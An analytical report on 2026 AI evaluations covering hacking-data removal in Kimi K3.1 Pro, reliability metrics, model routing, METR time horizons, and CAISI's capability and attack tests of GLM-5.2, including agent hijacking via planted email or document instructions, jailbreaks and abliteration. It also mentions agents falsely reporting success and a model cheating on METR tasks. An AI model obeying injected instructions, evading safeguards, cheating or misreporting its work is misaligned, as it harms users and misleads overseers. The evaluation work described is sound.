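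The drop from 90.5% to 81% is less certain than it looks. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The test could also have had 42 tasks, or another multiple of 21. But if it had 21, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks after the data removal, which could easily be chance. The margin of error on the difference would be about 21 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or a drop of 30 points. K3.1 Pro would also have gone from one task ahead of V4.1-Flash to one task behind. K3.1 Pro's improvement over Kimi K3, which solved seven tasks, is too large to be chance.

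In raw scores, the released model's gain over Kimi K3 was five sixths of the other version's. In log-odds, a fairer measure near the top of a scale, it was nearly three quarters.

If Moonshot removed the security material thoroughly, most of the gain in hacking therefore came without it. This is plausible because writing an exploit requires many ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why it crashes, trying a change and keeping going when it fails. Moonshot could hardly remove those skills from a model that it sells for coding.

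Moonshot withheld hacking from Kimi K3's training but trained the model in hundreds of other fields, which is close to the experiment that could show whether models have one deep ability or many separate ones. The model still improved greatly at hacking, which favours a shared ability. But hacking and programming are closely related, so the result is only weak evidence about whether training in code would also improve, for example, legal reasoning.

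The small drop has other possible explanations. Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming because a discussion of a bug is often also about a security flaw. K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its first general training. Removing security material from that training too might have had a larger effect.

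Moonshot's result also weakens The Decoder's explanation for Kimi K3's poor hacking scores in July. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of exploits, and The Decoder suggested that this made Kimi K3 weak at hacking. If missing examples were the main cause, K3.1 Pro should have stayed weak after Moonshot removed its security data, but the score rose from 33% to 81%. Kimi K3 may instead have needed more training on long coding tasks.

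Other abilities may be easier to separate. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose training data had been filtered for safety. It found that the filtering reduced the targeted ability without much damage to the rest. This separation is probably easier in biology because dangerous knowledge there depends more on particular data, while hacking draws on skills that a coding model learns throughout its training.

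*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights for K3.1 Pro that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considered the model to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard does not require a model to be bad at hacking, and it allows open-weight models to become more dangerous every year as long as closed models stay ahead. Moonshot justifies it by arguing that open-weight models also help defenders, such as organisations checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

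An independent test broadly supports Moonshot's account of how the model compares with others. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, four months before K3.1 Pro, and has stronger models. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI tested the released version, so even after the data removal, anyone can download a model that hacks about as well as the best closed models did in June.

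The removal may not last either. AISI found that the filtering of the protein models might not survive fine-tuning, and someone with enough computing power could train K3.1 Pro on the security material that Moonshot left out. The 90.5% version gives a rough idea of how much capability they could recover. They might do even better, because Moonshot was training a general coding model and an attacker could train for hacking alone.

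## Repeated runs: what a model can do once and what it does every time

Kimi K3 got through the whole simulated company network in one of its ten runs. That is enough for an intruder, who needs to get in only once, but a security firm that used the model to check its clients' networks would see it fail nine times out of ten.

### Two scores behind one average

Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a task on any one try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so

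P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success in all k tries) = p^k

A model that succeeds on 80% of tries (p = 0.8) is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries (k = 8), since its chance of failing all eight is about 1 in 390,000. But its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.8^8, or about 17%. For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a success rate of 98.7% on each try.

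A benchmark contains many tasks, and then the average doesn't determine either score. Here are two invented models that both average 50%.

| Model | Average | At least once in 8 tries | All 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B: solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A test that runs each task once can't distinguish these models. A user who has learned which half of the tasks model A can do may rely on it for those. Model B is never dependable, but it is very useful to someone who can check the results and try again.

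The formulas also assume that tries are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often aren't. If a faulty tool makes several runs fail at once, for example, extra tries help less than the formulas predict.

### Who can use a lucky success

The at-least-once score is usually the right one for questions about misuse, because an attacker can disregard failed attempts. It fits best when success is easy to recognise, as with an exploit that either takes control of the target or doesn't. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network is 10%, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one complete break-in. The same arithmetic applies to repeated attacks on a model's safeguards. However, one success in ten runs is only a rough guide to Kimi K3's true rate, and in a real network a failed run might alert the defenders before the intruder could start another.

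A user who depends on the model needs the all-tries score. *τ-bench* (2024), the forerunner of the τ²-Bench test with simulated customers, introduced this score for work such as customer service. It named the score pass^k to distinguish it from pass@k, the at-least-once score already used for code. The at-least-once score is useful for code because automatic tests can pick out a working program from many bad ones, but a shop can't repeat a conversation with a customer and keep the best version.

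*τ-bench* estimates the all-tries score by calculating the share of possible sets of runs that contain only successes. If a model succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, 12,870 of the 125,970 possible sets of eight contain only successes, which gives a score of 10%. Calculating 0.8^8 is simpler and gives 17%, but this method overestimates the score on average. The observed success rate is sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it, and taking the eighth power enlarges the overestimates more than it shrinks the underestimates.

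*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in the benchmark's first results, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single try and 25% on all eight tries. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them on all eight tries. A good part of its average must therefore have come from tasks it solved nearly every time.

### Business tasks, twenty times each

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. Their benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. If a customer wants to change a booking, for example, the agent has to ask for missing details, check the company's policy and change the right record without touching any others. Software inspects the company's database afterwards. Each model tried every task 20 times.

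| Model | Average | All 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are one point apart, but Astra had well over twice as many tasks that it completed in every run. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so it failed about 6% in every run. On 76% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Those tasks contributed 40 points to its average, so it must have solved them about half the time. Kimi K3 is therefore quite close to model B.

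Astra is more like model A. On the 53% of tasks it didn't always solve, its success rate was only about 21%. Astra is the better of the two for a company that wants to automate some of its customer service and leave the rest to its staff. It is also nearly as dependable as Claude Opus 5, although its average is eight points lower.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, which is also an AI model and varies its wording between runs. But every agent dealt with the same kind of customer, so this variation is unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Kimi K3.

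Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their main fault. On average, about 80% were tool failures, in which a lookup found nothing or a tool returned an error, and the agent didn't recover or carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent made a change that left the database wrong, and sometimes it still reported success, so someone who reads only the final message may not know which runs to repeat. Repeating a run is also harder in practice than in the test, where the researchers reset the database before every try. A company whose agent has refunded the wrong customer has to correct the refund before trying again.

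Coding agents are inconsistent too. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks, scores were two to three times as high when one success in three tries was enough as when all three tries had to succeed. A small gap between these two scores can also mean that a model fails consistently. GLM-5.3-Flash had no gap on one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, because it failed all 18 tasks on all three tries.

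### Choosing the best of 21 models

A user who isn't tied to one model can also give different tasks to different models. This can improve results even when a general factor accounts for most of the agreement between benchmarks. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 led in three of the five fields but completed only 50% of the travel tasks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4. Kimi K3 was slightly ahead in retail. Sending each field's tasks to the model that did best there would have raised the overall average from 66.5% to 70.5%, with nearly all of the gain coming from travel.

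In *The Capability Frontier* (June 2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues calculated how well a selector could perform if it always made the best choice for each question. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, mostly of coding but also of reasoning, medicine and factual accuracy, with ten tries per question. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are all now about a year old or more.

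| What the selector does | Average score | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | none |
| Picks the best model for each question before seeing any answers | 88.8% | 54% |
| Sees one answer from every model and keeps a correct one, if there is one | 91.7% | 66% |
| Sees ten answers from every model and keeps a correct one, if there is one | 95.2% | 82% |

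Half of the 12.8-point gain (6.4 points) comes from choosing the right model for each question, because different models are good at different questions. Seeing an answer from every model and recognising a correct one adds 2.9 points, and nine more tries per model add 3.5. The researchers measure improvement by the share of errors removed, and on that measure the choice of model accounts for about two thirds of it (54 out of 82).

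This split depends partly on the order of the steps. If the researchers had begun by running the best single model ten times, they would have attributed to repetition some correct answers that another model could also have produced.

The error figures look more impressive than the scores because each is an average of 16 percentages, and a benchmark with few errors left counts as much as a hard one. On HumanEval-X's C++ problems, picking the best model raised the score from 95.1% to 99.3%, which removed 86% of the errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a much harder test, it raised the score from 40.8% to 49.0%, which removed 14%. The reductions are 36%, 53% and 73% when calculated from the average scores instead. The paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, overstates the result on either calculation because the 82% refers to errors, not performance.

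### Lucky maxima and lucky guesses

Picking the best model for each question requires estimating how often each model solves it, and ten tries give a noisy estimate. Suppose all 21 models would solve a certain question half the time. After ten tries each, the luckiest model would have about eight successes. A selector that relied on those results would appear to reach 79% on average, although its true success rate would be 50% whichever model it picked.

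Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by tracking how the selector's apparent score fell as they used more tries, then extending the curve to an unlimited number of tries. The correction lowered the average only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but it lowered the score on BigCodeBench, a coding test, by 4.5 points. The corrected scores are still somewhat uncertain because the simplest form of the curve needed about 50 tries to fit well in their simulations, and they had only ten. They used a more flexible curve instead and checked it against a second statistical model.

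The scores of 91.7% and 95.2% include every lucky guess, because the selector there sees the correct answers and keeps any response that matches. This matters most for multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, selecting from one answer by each of the 21 models was enough for a perfect score. But if all 21 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 99.8% of the time, so the perfect score is very weak evidence of what the models know.

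The gain from choosing the best model for each question also varies widely between tests. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that a perfect choice among three models would add 4.5 points to the best one's 88.4% on business questions. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), which limited how long models could reason, a perfect choice among four added 27.8 points on GPQA. Some of that gain is probably luck again, since at least one of four random guessers would be right 68% of the time.

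### Selectors people can use

No real user has a perfect selector, because it would have to know the right answers already. Fowler and colleagues state that they assume one that makes no mistakes and costs nothing. The lead authors work at Martian, which sells model-routing software that sends each request to a suitable model, so the company has a commercial interest in large gains from choosing well.

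Even without counting the cost of a judge, ten answers from every model cost about 55 times as much as one answer from the best model. The selector could match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost by picking the cheapest model that would succeed on each question, but that too requires knowing in advance which models will succeed.

*Wavering Oracles* (2026) compares a perfect way of choosing among models for each question with a practical one. The best of seven models scored 95.3%, and perfect selection would have reached 99.8%. The practical method, which relied on each model's record in the question's subject, reached 96.2%, a fifth of the possible gain. With three weaker models, it gained about one point out of a possible 11.5.

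Voting or averaging helps less than one might hope, partly because models often make the same mistakes. By the paper's calculation, the seven models were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

A computer can pick out a correct answer from repeated attempts when it can check the result, for instance by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. The at-least-once score is then close to what a user willing to run the model many times will get, provided the tests are thorough. For legal advice or a research plan, the user has to judge the answers and may not be able to tell which one is good.

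### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

To measure a model's time horizon, the evaluation group METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs the model six times on each task. It then fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task lengths, in human working time, at which the success rate on this curve is 50% and 80%. The models typically work several times faster than people.

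For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the task lengths were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the length by a factor of more than five. Extending the same curve to 99% would give about half a minute, but that is a crude extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

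The all-tries formula helps explain why task length and reliability are closely related. Suppose a job consists of 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and it can't recover from a mistake. It will finish the job 37% of the time (0.99^100). Halving its error rate per step would raise that to 61%, or let it finish jobs twice as long 37% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, lists greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of longer time horizons.

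GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes comes from a curve that averages over tasks as well as tries, so GPT-5 may solve some 25-minute tasks every time and others much less often. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it about halfway between models A and B for tasks of this length. Over six runs of each task, it would have succeeded at least once on about 67% of the tasks and all six times on about 33%.

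Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing task length from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The task length at which GPT-5 succeeds 80% of the time falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate can change that length a lot.

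METR has been running out of tasks long enough to test newer models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. In June 2026, the 50% length for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. It was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The 11-hour figure is the most sensible of the three for a user who wants dependable work, but METR considers none of them robust.

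The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizon lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how it treated the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizon lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Models were weaker where a task required judgment. For example, METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and found none of the designs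 useful. More tries at that task would not have helped much unless someone was willing to read all the designs.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete the research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. It counts a task as complete only if the agent finished it without human intervention. EconoTimes summarises the figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

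| Work | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March, then October 2026 | 23%, then 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March, then October 2026 | 13%, then 35% |

Researchers chose these tasks for their work rather than for a test, so the tasks are closer to ordinary use than a benchmark is. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March could reflect better agents, researchers' better sense of what agents can do, or both. The figures are also averages over different assignments, like a benchmark score from single runs. The 79% could mean that agents reliably handle about four out of five kinds of monitoring,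 or that they miss something at random in about one run out of five.

Serving code may still be worth handing to an agent despite the lower score, because an engineer can test the code before using it. Suppose a piece of code takes three hours to write, the agent succeeds 25% of the time, and a failed attempt is useless. Trying the agent first saves 45 minutes of writing on average, so it is worthwhile if checking the result takes less time than that. Monitoring is harder to check, because the agent's job is to notice what the researcher is not watching for. If the agent misses a problem without asking for help, the researcher may find out only after days of wasted computing.

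## GLM-5.2: capability tests and attack tests of the same model

An agent's run can fail because the model refuses the task or a filter cuts it off, regardless of skill or luck. Testers have to remove these obstacles to measure what a model can do, but leave them in place to measure how well the obstacles work. In July 2026 CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 that included both kinds of test. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no developer claims to check on these subjects.

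### Safeguards off, then on

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests. For the attack tests, it used the public versions of Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which have those safeguards on. The name "Opus 4.8" therefore refers to two different systems in the same assessment.

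Mixing the two settings would have made both the capability results and the attack results misleading. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but its filters block half of its attempts at random. With the filters on, it would score 30% and rank below an unfiltered model that can solve 40%. Anyone who got round the filters would then have twice the ability that the score suggested. Conversely, attacking a closed model with its filters off would count successes that no member of the public could repeat.

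CAISI ran GLM-5.2 the same way in the capability tests and the attack tests. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding filters, because someone who hosts the model gets none. The attack tests therefore compare American products with a Chinese model that has no added filters. That comparison is fair for questions about misuse, since an attacker will choose the least protected version, but less so for a business that would use GLM-5.2 through a provider with its own filters. CAISI cautions that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

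Model-level safeguards stayed on throughout, so trained refusals could still have lowered capability scores. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). A few repeat attempts got past the refusals, and AISI describes its tests of recent open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Refusals therefore probably hid little of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, though they may have hidden more in a closed model with stricter training.

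### What GLM-5.2 can do

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Newer American models, tested with their filters off, did considerably better at hacking.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |

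On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. On PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. These scores don't support some of the early enthusiasm, such as the claim in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), published a week after the release, that GLM-5.2 rivalled both models as an agent.

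The description "close to Opus 4.6" also fits GLM-5.2's results on short tasks better than its results on long ones. The security company Irregular ran the model on three sets of tasks for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). GLM-5.2 solved three short tasks that required several steps of exploitation and a new approach when the first failed. It solved none of the open-ended research tasks and none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, on which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better. It often completed the early stages of a scenario but got no further, much as it had stalled at step 11 of AISI's simulated company network.

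### Published attacks and tailored ones

The other half of the assessment consists of five tests, one pair on agent hijacking and three on misuse.

| Test | What CAISI tried | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with published attacks | The best of 31 attacks for each model | No successful hijacking |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for each model | Resisted longer than other open-weight models, less long than US closed models |
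| Malicious cyber requests | 30 questions, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Building exploits | 10 ExploitBench tasks | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, with and without a public jailbreak | Answered more than US models, fewer than other Chinese models |

In the hijacking tests, an agent does an ordinary job for a user in a simulated office, and one of the items it reads contains an attacker's instructions. CAISI tested four attacker goals, with the instructions hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, it chose the published attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack on another set so that chance successes in the first would not inflate the result.

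A perfect record against published attacks is encouraging but limited evidence, because developers can train models to resist known attacks and attackers can write new ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest known attack on an earlier model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for that model using some of the user's tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

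CAISI also ran an automated search for attacks on each model. A program tests one candidate attack after another, and CAISI plots the success rate of the best one found so far against the number tried. Suppose the program needs 20 candidates to find an attack that works half the time on one model, and 200 on another. Both models might look secure after ten candidates and insecure after 1,000, but the curve shows that the second takes ten times as many candidates to reach that success rate. CAISI ran the search five times per model because a single search can find a strong attack early by chance.

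By this measure, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than the other open-weight models and easier than the American closed ones. But the search covered only one attacker's goal and one hiding place, and the goal can make a large difference. In CAISI's experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacks with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate was far higher for some goals and far lower for others. When the testers tried every attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, the average would have reached almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing. GLM-5.2 might therefore rank differently on another goal. The goals also differ in how much harm they do. One was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was running a malicious program.

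People may find attacks that a search program misses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. GLM-5.2's advantage over weaker open-weight models may therefore come more from specific training than from its general ability.

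In the contest, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but attacks on the less resistant models did not transfer to the more resistant ones. If most published attacks were developed on older, weaker models, a newer model can resist a whole collection of them and still be vulnerable to an attack made for it.

### The same work under two descriptions

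GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 cyber requests, each of which had a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The ExploitBench tasks had no malicious framing. The model could work on them for up to 300 messages, and CAISI counted how many messages it completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, although a working exploit brings an attacker closer to a break-in than answers to many of the 30 requests would.

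These results suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on whether the user admits to a bad purpose. Attackers have no reason to admit to one, so such refusals mostly stop careless or naive people.

But a model that refused all exploit-building would also turn away people with good reasons to ask, such as security staff who build exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. Scale AI, which tests models for their developers, counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. It reasons that most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders, and that attackers can turn to a more permissive model (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, 2026). GLM-5.2 has been the more permissive model for a defender. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the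 website where many people download open-weight models, used it to fight off an attacker after a commercial frontier model had refused to help.

The model refused none of the ten exploit tasks, which shows that its safeguards leave this work open to everyone, including intruders as well as people repairing the software. Z.ai can't check who downloads GLM-5.2 because the file is public, but a closed developer can partly separate the two groups by checking who its users are. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 software flaws with it, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

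Oathout and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by scoring every conversation twice. Graders first judge how harmful the request is from the prompt alone, because seeing the answer can make the prompt look more innocent or more malicious than it is. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A working program that scans for flaws is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if they had named a target. By this standard, an exploit that GLM-5.2 built from a neutral request would be rated less serious than the same exploit built for someone who had named a victim.

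CAISI's samples are too small for precise rates. If a model complied with six of the 30 cyber requests, its compliance rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Zero refusals in ten exploit tasks are compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 26%. All ten tasks also involve attacking V8, so they don't show how GLM-5.2 would respond to a neutral request for another kind of attack.

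Two other tests give some support. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on a much larger set of 1,849 prompts written by people. Oathout and colleagues counted an answer as a violation only if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the two best stayed below 1%. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, though Scale AI does sell this kind of testing.

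### Answers that comply without helping

CAISI scored responses to the 30 cyber requests and the biology questions in two ways, because an answer may comply and still be of no use to the person who asked. An AI grader judged whether each response fully complied. A separate score measured relevant detail as the percentage of keywords on a list for that question that appeared in the response. If a list had 20 keywords, a refusal with an explanation might contain two, a vague answer five and a thorough answer 15. The grader might count the last two as equally compliant, although only the thorough answer would help much.

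GLM-5.2's answers often contained less relevant detail with the most effective public jailbreak than with no jailbreak. The jailbreak may have triggered refusals of questions the model would otherwise have partly answered. It may also have got the model to comply but made its answers worse. A tester could check for this second effect by comparing the level of detail with and without the jailbreak only among responses that complied.

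In either case, an attacker would often have done better to ask directly than to use one of these jailbreaks, which is why CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks. As with hijacking, this result applies only to published attacks, and a jailbreak written for GLM-5.2 might work better. CAISI ran a tailored search for hijacking attacks but doesn't report one for jailbreaks.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a wrong answer full of the right terms would score higher for detail than a short correct answer in unusual words. The greater detail is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.2 knows more biology. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that includes biology, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, so the difference in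 detail probably has more to do with willingness to answer than with knowledge.

Hacking is the clearest example of GLM-5.2 complying with requests it could not fully carry out. It kept working on all ten exploit tasks, but in the later joint test by CAISI and AISI, it never gained full control of the target on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Judged only by refusals, it would get the worst possible rating on these tasks, which overstates the danger. But a partly built exploit can save a skilled attacker a good deal of work, so it would also be wrong to rate the model harmless because it completed no exploits.

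An attacker's chance of success on one try is the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. If a model can complete half of a set of attacks but its safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the attacker succeeds 2.5% of the time. With a model that refuses nothing but can complete only a tenth of the attacks, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. The second model is therefore more useful to an attacker, even though it can complete only a fifth as many of the attacks. If someone finds a reliable way around the first model's safeguards, the first model becomes the more useful one.

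### When the attacker has the weights

These refusals all came from GLM-5.2 as Z.ai trained it, but anyone with the weights can retrain it. People can also use abliteration, which alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing. CAISI used only prompts and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Most people who want to misuse it wouldn't need the skill to alter it, because one person can do so and share copies.

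A refusal test of a closed model measures a barrier that attackers have to get past every time and that the developer can repair, whereas the same test of an open-weight model measures only the default behaviour of an unaltered copy. The result is still useful because many businesses will build products on GLM-5.2 without altering it, and their customers will encounter its refusals. Some casual misusers will also give up after a refusal instead of looking for an altered copy.

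CAISI tested no altered version of GLM-5.2, so its results do little to support an argument that releasing the weights is safe. That argument needs tests of a version that refuses nothing. The gap probably matters little for exploit-building, where the model already refused nothing. It could matter a great deal for biology and for openly malicious questions, where the model may have refused to share knowledge that an altered copy would provide.

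Hijacking is different because the user is the victim. A company that runs GLM-5.2 as an agent has no reason to remove the model's defences and can add filters, and an attacker who sends the agent an email can't alter the weights on the company's servers. Releasing the weights therefore weakens the resistance that CAISI measured much less than it weakens the refusals. But attackers can download the same model and test attacks on it privately for as long as they like, with no account for a developer to ban. The later part of the automated search is therefore more relevant than the early part for an open-weight model.

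Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran the comparison itself, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

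### Ability and safeguards in one table

The table below groups the models in CAISI's assessment by hacking ability and strength of safeguards. "Higher" ability means scoring clearly above GLM-5.2 on the two hacking benchmarks. "Stronger" safeguards means answering far fewer of the sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did. The table uses the biology questions because CAISI reports a clearer difference between countries on them than on any other misuse test.

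| | Stronger safeguards | Weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Higher hacking ability | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | None |
| Lower hacking ability | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

Mythos Preview belongs in the upper row, but CAISI did not test its safeguards. CAISI tested the safeguards of Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, but its table of benchmark scores omits both models.

The positions depend on which tests define the rows and columns. If the saturated mathematics tests defined the rows, every model in the table would be in the upper row. If openly malicious hacking questions defined the columns, GLM-5.2 could reasonably be placed in the left column. For an attacker willing to use altered weights, every open-weight model effectively belongs in the right column.

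GLM-5.3 soon filled the upper right cell, the most worrying one. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and their attacks on its safeguards put it in the right column. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn. AISI found it about equal to Claude Mythos 5 in simulated networks, and anyone can alter its weights.

In the lower row, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 have similar hacking ability but different safeguards. An intruder would have good reason to prefer GLM-5.2 for openly available exploit work, while a company worried about hijacking would have reason to prefer Opus 4.6. Neither would have a reason to choose based on a capability score alone.

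## Four flagship models under the same attacks: what a failed attack proves

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked the flagship models of four American companies in the same month that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. FAR.AI's test was much larger than CAISI's, and each company's safeguards were in place. It found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met its standard. How much the failed attacks prove depends on how many there were, how the testers chose them, and whether the same attacks would have worked on a weaker model.

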